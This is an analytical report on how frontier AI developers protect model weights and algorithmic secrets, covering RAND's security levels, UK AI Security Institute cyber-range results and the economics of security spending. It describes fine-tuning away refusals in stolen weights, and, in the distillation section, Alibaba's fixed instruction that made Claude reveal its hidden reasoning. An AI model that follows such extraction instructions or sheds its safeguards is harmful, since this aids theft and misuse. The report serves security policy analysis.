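# Security investment in frontier AI model weights and algorithmic secrets

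## Model weights, algorithmic secrets and the five levels of protection

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of the day. They hold two assets that competitors, criminals and foreign intelligence services have reason to steal. The first is the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the trained model. The second is its algorithmic secrets, the unpublished know-how behind it. Security investment is everything a developer gives up to protect these assets from theft. It includes money for staff, equipment and testing, as well as the research and product work that precautions slow down or prevent (the friction cost).

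Outsiders cannot easily tell whether developers invest enough in security. No leading developer appears to publish its security budget, and a budget figure would mean little without a measure of the protection it buys. The usual measure comes from RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation, which grades protection by the kind of attacker it would probably stop.

### Weights

A language model produces text through a long calculation, and the weights are the numbers in that calculation. They start random. During training, a program compares the model's prediction of the next word in a passage with the real next word, then adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After many repetitions over a huge amount of text, the weights encode nearly all of the model's abilities.

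Model weights are cheap to store but expensive to produce. Each weight takes up one or two bytes, so a model with a trillion weights fills one or two terabytes, about what an ordinary external hard drive holds. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) likewise puts the size of frontier models in the terabytes. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who copies the file avoids those costs, along with the cost of the earlier research and data collection.

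To use the file, a thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit into the calculation. A model of this size will not run on a laptop, but suitable servers can be rented, and in 2024 RAND put the cost of running a frontier model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). A skilled engineer might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

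Theft also removes most of what keeps a model from doing harm. Developers filter requests and answers, keep logs and can close accounts, but these checks run on their own servers and don't apply to a stolen copy. Developers also train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a cyberattack. A stolen copy keeps this training, but anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals by training the model a little further. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, has described the same problem for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Users can strip out the safeguards, share copies and run the model on private machines, and AISI calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four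 months ago*.

A developer cannot recall model weights once they have leaked. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one, and arguably two, leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time: a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. The question of security spending applies only to closed models, because weights that a developer has chosen to publish no longer need guarding.

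### Algorithmic secrets

Two years later, RAND addressed algorithmic secrets in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines insights as new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems materially better, more efficient or easier to deploy. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and common knowledge in the field. The paper's examples are all published methods, but they show what such a secret looks like.

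They sort insights by the stage at which they help:

- **Training.** The transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, lets a model weigh each word in a passage against the others. Most large language models now build on it.
- **Post-training.** In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training steers the first model towards answers that score well. This costs little next to the original training run and can change a model's usefulness a great deal.
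- **Inference**, meaning the running of the finished model. A model in the middle of an answer has to hold intermediate results in the chip's memory. PagedAttention, published in 2023, stores these in small blocks instead of reserving one long stretch for every request, so a server wastes less memory and can serve more users at once.

For a security team, the main difference between model weights and algorithmic secrets is size. A terabyte of weights takes about 22 hours to transfer over a connection of 100 megabits per second, which gives defenders a chance to notice. A developer can also keep the few complete copies on guarded servers and have staff use the model through software that never gives them the file. A written outline of the transformer's central idea might take a page, or about five kilobytes, short enough for an employee to memorize and take out of the building.

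Algorithmic secrets are hard to protect for reasons beyond their small size. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a single training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and in its developers' memories, so securing the code alone is not enough. Exposure also grows with the number of people who need the insight for their daily work, and outsiders can infer some insights from how the product behaves. The 20 experts whom RAND consulted in 2025 worried most about people, such as staff who talk too freely at conferences, former employees and recruits with a second employer. Workshop participants said that some of the field's most valuable ideas could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The researchers also found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, which complicates any plan to protect only the most valuable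 insights.

Stolen algorithmic secrets are harder to use than stolen weights. Anyone with enough hardware can run a stolen model immediately, but a stolen method is useful only to a thief who also has the chips, data and engineers to train a model with it. Such a thief may be able to use the method for successive models.

### Five attackers, five levels

For its 2024 framework, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff of frontier AI companies, and reviewed public records of past break-ins. It identified 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories are common to ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, misusing stolen credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five cover weaknesses specific to AI systems, access to hard-to-reach data and networks, physical entry, suppliers,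 and people who take bribes or give in to threats. The AI category includes distillation, which means training a new model on the original's outputs to copy part of its ability without touching the weights. The most extreme vector on the list is a military takeover of the premises.

RAND found that attackers had already used the vast majority of these vectors against real organisations. It also stressed that strong defences against one category do not make up for weak defences against another. For example, excellent network security does little good if a second copy of the weights sits on a poorly guarded machine.

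RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. The table gives shortened versions of RAND's definitions, with an example for each.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources behind one operation | Plain example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person of limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist who tries the same well-known tricks on hundreds of companies |
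| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A freelance hacker who moves on when the first attempts fail |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with legitimate access | A researcher with a grievance who copies files before resigning |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure and legal cover | A foreign intelligence agency with the developer on its ordinary list of targets |
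| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | A major power that makes the theft of one model a national priority |

The budget ceiling rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. The dollar figures understate what states can do, because a state has usually paid for its tools and infrastructure long before an operation begins. OC3 includes both disgruntled employees and criminal gangs, which have little in common, but RAND judges that robust defence against either takes a comparable level of investment.

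To work out which defences belong at which level, RAND asked its experts how likely one operation of each class would be to succeed with each attack vector. One vector is finding and using an existing flaw in the machine-learning software around a model. In the press release for the report, RAND (2024) gave an amateur less than a 20 percent chance of succeeding this way and the strongest state more than 80 percent. RAND's complete scores give a lone professional a 20 to 40 percent chance, and give both crime syndicates or insiders and standard state operations a 60 to 80 percent chance.

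These numbers are rounded expert opinion, and the experts agreed far more about amateurs than about states. The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with SL1 protection, so a well-defended developer should do better. "Success" means a useful step towards the weights, which may fall well short of obtaining them. However, each score covers a single attempt. If ten independent operations each had a 20 percent chance, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent.

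RAND derived a simple rule from the scores, then adjusted it in consultation with the experts. A defence against an attack vector begins at the lowest security level whose attacker has more than a 20 percent chance of using that vector. For example, planting a recruit inside the company is beyond the first three classes of attacker but realistic for a state, so defences against planted recruits begin at SL4.

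A security level is thus a claim about which attackers would probably fail, and its list of measures is RAND's estimate of the minimum needed to make that claim true. The claim is weaker at the highest level. RAND wrote that a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, but only that a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority ones. In 2024 it considered SL5 unachievable for the time being. Its experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed sharply about the two highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

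RAND said that the lists are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A developer may reach the same protection by other means, and one that adopts every item may still have a vulnerability that the list does not cover. RAND also left open which level any given model needs. The 2026 work on insights similarly defines insight security levels ISL1 to ISL5 against the same five attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that a developer might sensibly protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second.

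### How AI changes the attackers

RAND's 2024 scores reflect what attackers could do that year. RAND flagged several scores as liable to change very fast, including those for social engineering (tricking staff) and every AI-specific attack vector. Since then, AISI has produced the clearest measurements of how much AI adds to an attacker's abilities.

The best models succeeded at fewer than 9 percent of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and around half by 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 percent on a set of expert-level tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

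AISI also tracks the length of task, in human working time, that a model can finish alone four times out of five. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then exceeded both trends. There is little doubt that the length is increasing, but the exact pace is uncertain because only six tasks in the set take a human expert eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them.

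Single tasks are a poor test of whether a model can carry out a whole intrusion, so AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model must chain many steps together. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours by AISI's estimate. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, as Computing reported in *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A later version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven earlier models and found that their performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the computing budget, with no plateau observed. To that extent, attackers can make up for a lack of skill by buying more computing.

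The Last Ones was a weakly defended network, though, so one could fairly object that real targets are harder. AISI then spent five months on a tougher range, Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved it. Both succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

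That price is well below the $1,000 that defines an amateur operation in RAND's scheme. But the result does not show that amateurs can now do the work of a crime syndicate, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and the network was small, with no human defenders watching it. One standard Windows protection was also off for technical reasons, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate outside evaluation, found a meaningful risk to real-world systems but no successful attack on a fully hardened target. It also found almost no progress in evading detection, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 52 percent against 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Evasion matters a lot for weight theft because a thief has to get a terabyte out without anyone stopping the transfer.

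The safeguards are a less durable obstacle. AISI estimates that open-weight models, whose safeguards any user can remove, trail the leading closed models on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder. AISI has also said that open-weight models may reach abilities comparable to those of the Astra models in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

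Under RAND's rule, this changes the defences each level requires but not the levels' definitions. SL1 will still mean protection against one person with limited skill, a few days and $1,000. But once such a person has more than a 20 percent chance of exploiting a flaw in the machine-learning software, SL1 must include defences against that, and a developer that implemented only the 2024 list of defences no longer has SL1 protection. The shift will be uneven across types of attack. AISI's tests cover digital attacks, not bribery, planted recruits or physical entry. The same models also help defenders, who AISI notes already report significant advances in finding their own vulnerabilities, though a developer benefits only if it pays for the search and the repairs.

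Security advice to ordinary organisations has already become more demanding. In 2024, RAND's list for SL2 included frequent software updates. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that, after the Zero Energy result, the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence agency, urged organisations in general to find and fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days. Few of those organisations hold anything as tempting to attackers as a frontier model.

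## What a stolen model or method is worth

A developer whose model weights are stolen still has them, because the thief took a copy. The damage comes from what other people can now do with that copy. There are four ways to value this damage, and the losses fall on different people.

| Value | What it counts | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of making the asset again | Computing power, data, staff time and failed experiments | Nobody directly, since this is what the thief saves |
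| Profit lost to a rival | Lost customers and forced price cuts | The owner, though customers may gain from lower prices |
| Lead time lost | The months by which the thief's progress moves forward | The owner and, if the thief is a foreign state, the owner's country |
| Harm to third parties | Cyberattacks, weapons development and other misuse | The victims, most of whom have no connection with the developer |

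These values overlap, so adding them together would double-count. For example, a developer loses profit largely because it has lost lead time. The values can also differ enormously for the same theft. If an intelligence agency secretly uses a stolen model, the developer may lose no sales while the agency's targets suffer badly. The policy researcher Brundage writes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that the public may never learn of a breach, in which case the company suffers no direct financial or reputational harm.

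### Training costs and lost sales

The cost of recreating a model is the easiest of the four to estimate. 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with the first author of RAND's 2024 report, puts the thief's saving at hundreds of millions of dollars at least, and probably a lot more with talent and infrastructure included. By August 2025, the cost of a frontier training run was approaching $1 billion, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). Anthropic's total spending on computing and infrastructure was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. These totals cover all of the company's computing, so they are a poor guide to the cost of any one model.

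The estimate also depends heavily on which costs it includes. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that this figure left out earlier research and experiments, and cite analysts who put the company's total hardware spending well above $500 million. A rival that already had the machines and knew exactly what to do could repeat the run for roughly $5.6 million.

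Stolen weights are worth no more to a thief than the cost of the cheapest other way to get a model with similar abilities. The thief could train one, distil one from the original's outputs, or wait for someone to publish a comparable model for free. The training cost is therefore only an upper limit on the weights' value, and for a model already on sale it is probably far too high.

Lost profit is harder to estimate. Anthropic's annual revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $65 billion by August 2026, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026). At that rate, losing 1 percent of sales for four months would reduce revenue by about $217 million. Profit would fall by somewhat less because the company would no longer pay to serve those customers.

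A theft might take less than 1 percent. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that a thief could make money by selling public access to a stolen model. A state such as Russia lacks the hardware and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. He makes an exception for a model that was not previously available to the public and offers the best performance for its price. A commercial rival with its own data centres could compete on price, but selling a recognisable copy would invite lawsuits. The rival would do better to study the stolen model privately and use it to improve its own products, and the owner might never be able to trace the lost sales to the theft.

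### How quickly weights lose value

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the leading closed models between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared models using an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap averaged 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

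This test was generous to the open models, because Epoch AI counted one as level with a closed model if it beat that model in at least 5 percent of simulated reruns of the data. When Epoch AI required the open model's central estimate to be strictly higher, the gap grew to six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

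Other measures give a similar range. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. For cyber abilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. A lag of three to eight months seems a fair summary.

Stealing a released model only saves a thief the wait until a comparable one becomes available. If that lag is four months, a copy taken on release day gives a four-month advantage, and a copy taken three months later gives one month. A state operation that takes a year, as RAND's fourth class of attacker might, would be far too slow if it started on release day. A competent agency would instead first gain access to the developer's network, which keeps its value as individual models age, and then take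 whatever model was newest.

Open-weight models may not remain available as a free alternative to stolen ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases and that Meta has wavered on publishing weights. Copying also shortens the lag between open and closed models, because several developers of leading open models have trained them on the outputs of closed ones. If closed developers managed to stop this, the lag would probably grow and stolen weights would be worth more.

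### Models that nobody can buy

The case for guarding weights is strongest for unreleased models. Epoch AI measures the lag from release dates, but developers have their models for months before release. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI had a model that had reached gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI Frontiers reported that it would stay unreleased for months.

If a developer keeps a model to itself for six months and open developers take another four months after release to match it, a thief who copies the weights on the first day gets the model ten months before an open equivalent exists. A thief who copies them at release gets it only four months before. Outsiders cannot distill the model before release because they cannot query it. If the developer never releases the model, an open equivalent could take longer to appear.

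The advantage might also compound if the model can do AI research. AI Frontiers argues that a developer with such a model has good reason to keep it from competitors, and that China could combine a stolen one with its ability to build energy and infrastructure at scale to overturn the American lead. But running many copies of a model takes a lot of chips, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. That comparison covers two sites, not two countries. The research benefit may also still be small. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged the benefit of having the best models to be "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", though it expected that to change within a few years. The highest valuations of unreleased weights therefore depend on a forecast about automated research, which a reasonable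 person could discount heavily.

### Harm to people outside the company

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the spread of AI systems with the skills of hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Criminals have already used AI to do less extreme harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used Claude in a series of break-ins. At one airline, they reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. The airline and its passengers bore that loss. Anthropic could disrupt the operation, but it could not have done so if the criminals had been running a stolen copy of the model.

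The lag between closed and open-weight models limits this kind of harm too. If a comparable free model is only months away, theft mostly makes the harm possible sooner. Criminals don't need to steal a model for some attacks. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 for each of six releases.

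But a few months can matter a great deal. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before the same abilities spread without safeguards. A theft early in that period gives attackers the model before those repairs are made, allowing some attacks that the repairs would have prevented. The harm also depends on who the thief is, because a group that posts the weights online adds an unknown number of dangerous users, rather than the one added by a government that keeps them secret.

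### What a method is worth

A stolen method can keep giving the thief's models an advantage until something better replaces it or others discover it independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this period the method's shelf life, and it can last from weeks to years. In their example, someone who stole reinforcement learning from human feedback before it was published would not have gained a model to run, but could have used the method to improve each new generation of their own models.

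By one estimate, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, across language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023. A method that cuts the computing needed by a third makes each unit of computing 1.5 times as productive. At the estimated rate, that gain is worth 8 × log₂(1.5), or about 4.7 months of average progress.

The eight-month halving time is an unreliable basis for pricing any particular secret. The estimate covers only the period up to 2023, before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI says these models brought a much larger efficiency gain than most innovations. Epoch AI also points out that some methods, including the transformer, save proportionally more in larger training runs. A single halving time therefore cannot hold for every developer, and a small developer may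 gain less from the same secret than a large one.

The table shows how the shelf life of a stolen method affects a thief's total saving. It assumes that the method cuts the computing cost of a training run by a third, and that the thief starts a run every six months, beginning as soon as it has the method. The table covers two thieves, one whose runs would each cost $1 billion without the method and one whose runs would cost a tenth as much.

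| Shelf life | Runs that benefit | Saving on $1 billion runs | Saving on $100 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1 | $333 million | $33 million |
| Two years, at full value throughout | 4 | $1.33 billion | $133 million |
| Two years, with the advantage fading evenly | 4 | $833 million | $83 million |

A thief without the chips to use the secret could still sell it to someone who has them. But delay greatly reduces the secret's value when its advantage is short-lived. If a method gives a six-month advantage, and the thief gets it three months late and needs another three months to make it work, the advantage is gone before the first run begins.

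However, the table counts only final training runs. Epoch AI reports that most computing at AI developers goes to experiments, and that even MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), two Chinese developers with far smaller budgets, spend much more on experiments than on final runs. Stolen research notes showing which ideas had failed could therefore save a thief more than the method itself would.

The owner's loss is different again, because the owner still saves $333 million a run and loses only its exclusive use of the method. An owner with ten times a rival's computing power has the equivalent of a fifteenfold lead while it alone has the method, and a tenfold lead after the theft. A tenfold gap in computing power is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Stealing methods can remove the owner's advantage in know-how but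 not its advantage in hardware.

For a breakthrough that everyone can see, six months is probably more realistic than two years, because rivals who see that something works know where to look. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies likewise produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Rivals have no such hint about a training technique that leaves no trace in the finished product, so the lead it provides may well last longer, and stealing it would then save a rival more.

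### Distillation as a substitute for theft

A rival can distill a model without breaking in, by collecting its outputs through the public service. Developers also use distillation legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is over competitors using it secretly and on a large scale.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 16 million exchanges. In its September report, Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. It also counts over 23 million from Moonshot in the same months, over 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days, over 3.4 million from Zhipu in 17 days and over 400,000 from Xiaomi in 20 days.

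These counts and attributions come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter. Not every exchange became training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work, and that Alibaba used Claude to help build its research software.

The main target was the reasoning that Claude produces before its final answer, which is more useful for training than the answer alone. Anthropic normally shows users a summary of this reasoning. Alibaba got around this by adding a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning in the visible reply. Anthropic says the results helped train three versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

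Distillation transfers a good deal of a model's ability but not its safeguards. Anthropic found in its own research that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over.

But distillation copies a model only partially. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 79.8 percent for the original. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 percent. Epoch AI, which collected these results, says distilled models may do well on popular benchmarks and worse elsewhere. It also says that strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale training by trial and error in addition to distillation. Epoch guesses, from evidence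 it admits is patchy, that distillation cuts the computing needed severalfold, but less than tenfold.

Guarding the weights of a released model protects less than it seems to, because a well-funded rival can get much of the model's ability by distilling its outputs. Stolen weights provide the full ability at once, with no training, which matters most to thieves who could rent servers but could never train a competitive model. Brundage argues that some attackers will always want the real weights because distillation falls short for their purpose. That seems right, though it applies to fewer cases as distillation improves. Outsiders can't distill an unreleased model in this way, and Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use.

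Defences against distillation can also raise the value of the weights. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up on copying the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model after safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model, whose safeguards it judged weaker. A rival that runs out of models with weaker safeguards to copy has more reason to consider stealing the weights.

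### What the thief pays

RAND's 2024 report argued that stolen weights would give someone the full model at a tiny fraction of its training cost, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. In RAND's attacker classes, a standard operation by a leading state costs up to $10 million. If one in five succeeded, each stolen model would cost the thief up to $50 million, or a twentieth of the cost of a $1 billion training run. Compared with paying for that run, a $10 million operation would be worth trying at any chance of success above 1 percent.

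Distillation is cheap too. In a personal blog post, *So you want to steal a model?*, zeetwii estimated that the 16 million exchanges disclosed in February would cost about $3.2 million, or 20 cents each. At that price, Alibaba's 151 million would cost about $30 million. The true cost could be lower, since the resellers behind such campaigns often use stolen cards and credentials, or higher if the exchanges were longer than zeetwii assumed. The rival also has to pay for its own training. Still, if a model is already on sale, distilling it for $30 million compares well with spending $50 million to steal it and risking a diplomatic crisis.

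Methods may cost the least to obtain, because a rival can hire the people who know them. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year. A competitor that paid one of them ten times as much would spend $3.5 million a year, about 1 percent of what the method in the example saves on a single run.

At the other extreme, RAND assumes a budget of up to $1 billion for a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Brundage cites a similar reported cost for Stuxnet, the cyberattack that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and expected training runs to cost more than that soon, if they did not already. He wants security good enough that stealing a model costs much more than recreating it. By that standard, a developer would have to stop the $10 million operation, so that only something on the scale of Stuxnet had a chance,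 but would not have to make theft impossible.

This would remove the financial motive, but governments have other motives. American export controls aim to keep the best chips out of China, so a Chinese developer may be unable to repeat a $1 billion training run even if it has the money. A state whose developers are in that position might pay well over $1 billion for the weights, particularly those of an unreleased model, which it could neither distil nor expect to get for free.

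## How much a developer has reason to spend

No developer can be sure of stopping a state willing to spend heavily on theft. Security spending can only make theft less likely, and each further reduction usually costs more than the last. At some point, another dollar of security prevents less than a dollar of expected loss, and a company that considers only its own money should stop there. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Gordon and Loeb worked out where that point lies.

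### The Gordon-Loeb model

The model uses four quantities:

- **v** is the chance that thieves succeed if the company adds nothing to its present security.
- **L** is the loss if they do.
- **z** is the extra money that the company spends on security.
- **S(z, v)** is the chance of theft that remains after it has spent z.

Gordon and Loeb define L as the loss from a theft multiplied by the probability that someone attempts one. For a frontier developer, an attempt is close to certain, so L roughly equals the loss.

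A company that spends nothing extra has an expected loss of v × L. If it spends z, its expected loss falls to S(z, v) × L, but it has also paid z. It should therefore choose the z that minimises the total:

S(z, v) × L + z

Gordon and Loeb make three assumptions about S. Information that was never at risk stays safe. Spending nothing leaves the chance of theft at v. Each extra dollar lowers the chance, but by less than the dollar before, and no finite sum brings it to zero. Under these assumptions, the company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar, because any further spending would cost more than it saved. A theft therefore doesn't prove that the victim spent too little, since even the best budget leaves some risk.

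To get a number out of the model, one has to choose a formula for S. A simple one is S = v/(az + 1), where a measures how much protection a dollar buys. If a is 0.01 per million dollars, the first $100 million halves the chance of theft, and halving it again takes another $200 million. The total cost is then lowest at

z = (√(avL) − 1)/a

If avL is 1 or less, the company should add nothing.

### The 37 percent limit

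With this formula, the best budget is never more than 25 percent of the expected loss v × L, and it reaches that share only when avL equals 4. Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad families of formulas, one of which includes this one, the best budget stays below 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37 percent. For a 30 percent chance of losing $5 billion, that limit would be about $552 million.

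Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit holds for every formula that meets their assumptions. Willemson showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that it does not. He started with a formula in which spending a fixed sum, b, removes the risk completely, so that S = v(1 − z/b)^k for any z up to b, and zero after that. When k is just above 2, the best budget can come close to 50 percent of the expected loss, and Willemson showed that a slightly altered version of the formula meets all of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions. He then dropped a technical condition about how smoothly the curve bends, which let k fall almost to 1. Each dollar then removes nearly the same amount of risk until none remains, and the best budget can approach 100 percent of the expected loss. For example, if spending $1.4 billion would eliminate an expected loss of $1.5 billion at a steady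 rate, a company should be willing to spend the full $1.4 billion.

According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), the limit holds whenever S is log-convex in z. This means that each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

Ordinary improvements, such as faster software updates, probably fit that description, but protection against the strongest states may not. Isolating half of the network that holds the weights brings little benefit, so the last part of the money may buy most of the protection. Gordon and Loeb also assume that new measures have no large fixed costs and that the loss is not catastrophic, and they say their model is not meant for national assets. A government, or a company that fears ruin, would spend more than the model recommends. For a frontier developer,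 37 percent is a reasonable check on a budget meant to prevent commercial losses, but SL5 might justify spending more.

Under the second family of formulas, very vulnerable information can be so expensive to protect that the best budget for it is zero. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, spending pays only if the initial chance of a breach is between about 10 and 70 percent. They have in mind secrets that many people could leak, such as a company's plan to sell one of its divisions. Many algorithmic secrets are like this, and Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of them would cost too much.

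### A worked case

Suppose a developer has a 30 percent chance of having its weights stolen, a theft would cost it $5 billion, and the first $100 million of extra security would halve the risk. These numbers, like the others in the table below, are invented. Then avL is 0.01 × 0.3 × 5,000 = 15, and the best budget is (√15 − 1)/0.01, about $287 million.

That calculation leaves out the cost of slower research and delayed products. Suppose this friction costs the company three dollars for every dollar it spends on security. Each dollar of security then costs four dollars in total, so the company should spend only (√(avL/4) − 1)/a. Finally, suppose that a theft would also do $45 billion of harm to other people, and that someone who cared about everyone's losses set the budget.

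| Case | Loss counted | Best security budget | Friction cost | Remaining chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own loss, no friction | $5 billion | $287 million | None | About 8 percent |
| Company's own loss, with friction | $5 billion | $94 million | $281 million | About 15 percent |
| Everyone's loss, with friction | $50 billion | $512 million | $1.54 billion | About 5 percent |

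When security measures slow people down, the security budget falls by two thirds and the remaining risk doubles, although a theft would cost the company just as much. A small budget is therefore not proof of neglect, since it can be a sensible response to this friction.

The difference between $94 million and $512 million is underinvestment in the economist's sense. A budget of $94 million is right for the company's own purposes, but raising it to $512 million would reduce everyone's expected losses by $5.3 billion and cost another $1.7 billion, including friction.

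The size of this gap depends almost entirely on how much a theft harms others. If that harm were $1 billion rather than $45 billion, the best budget would rise only from $94 million to $112 million, and underinvestment would be a minor concern.

### Losses that the owner does not bear

Economists call a cost that falls on someone other than the decision-maker an externality. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argues that poor security owes at least as much to bad incentives as to bad technology. He gives the example of fraud at cash machines. When a bank disputed a customer's complaint in the United States, it had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of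 fraud. American banks had much less fraud while spending less on security.

Making the American banks pay for fraud led them to spend more effectively, though not to outspend the others. This matters for anyone who wants to judge developers by their security budgets.

The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) similarly concluded that private companies may rationally underinvest in cybersecurity because of externalities. The same reasoning applies to crimes committed with a stolen AI model.

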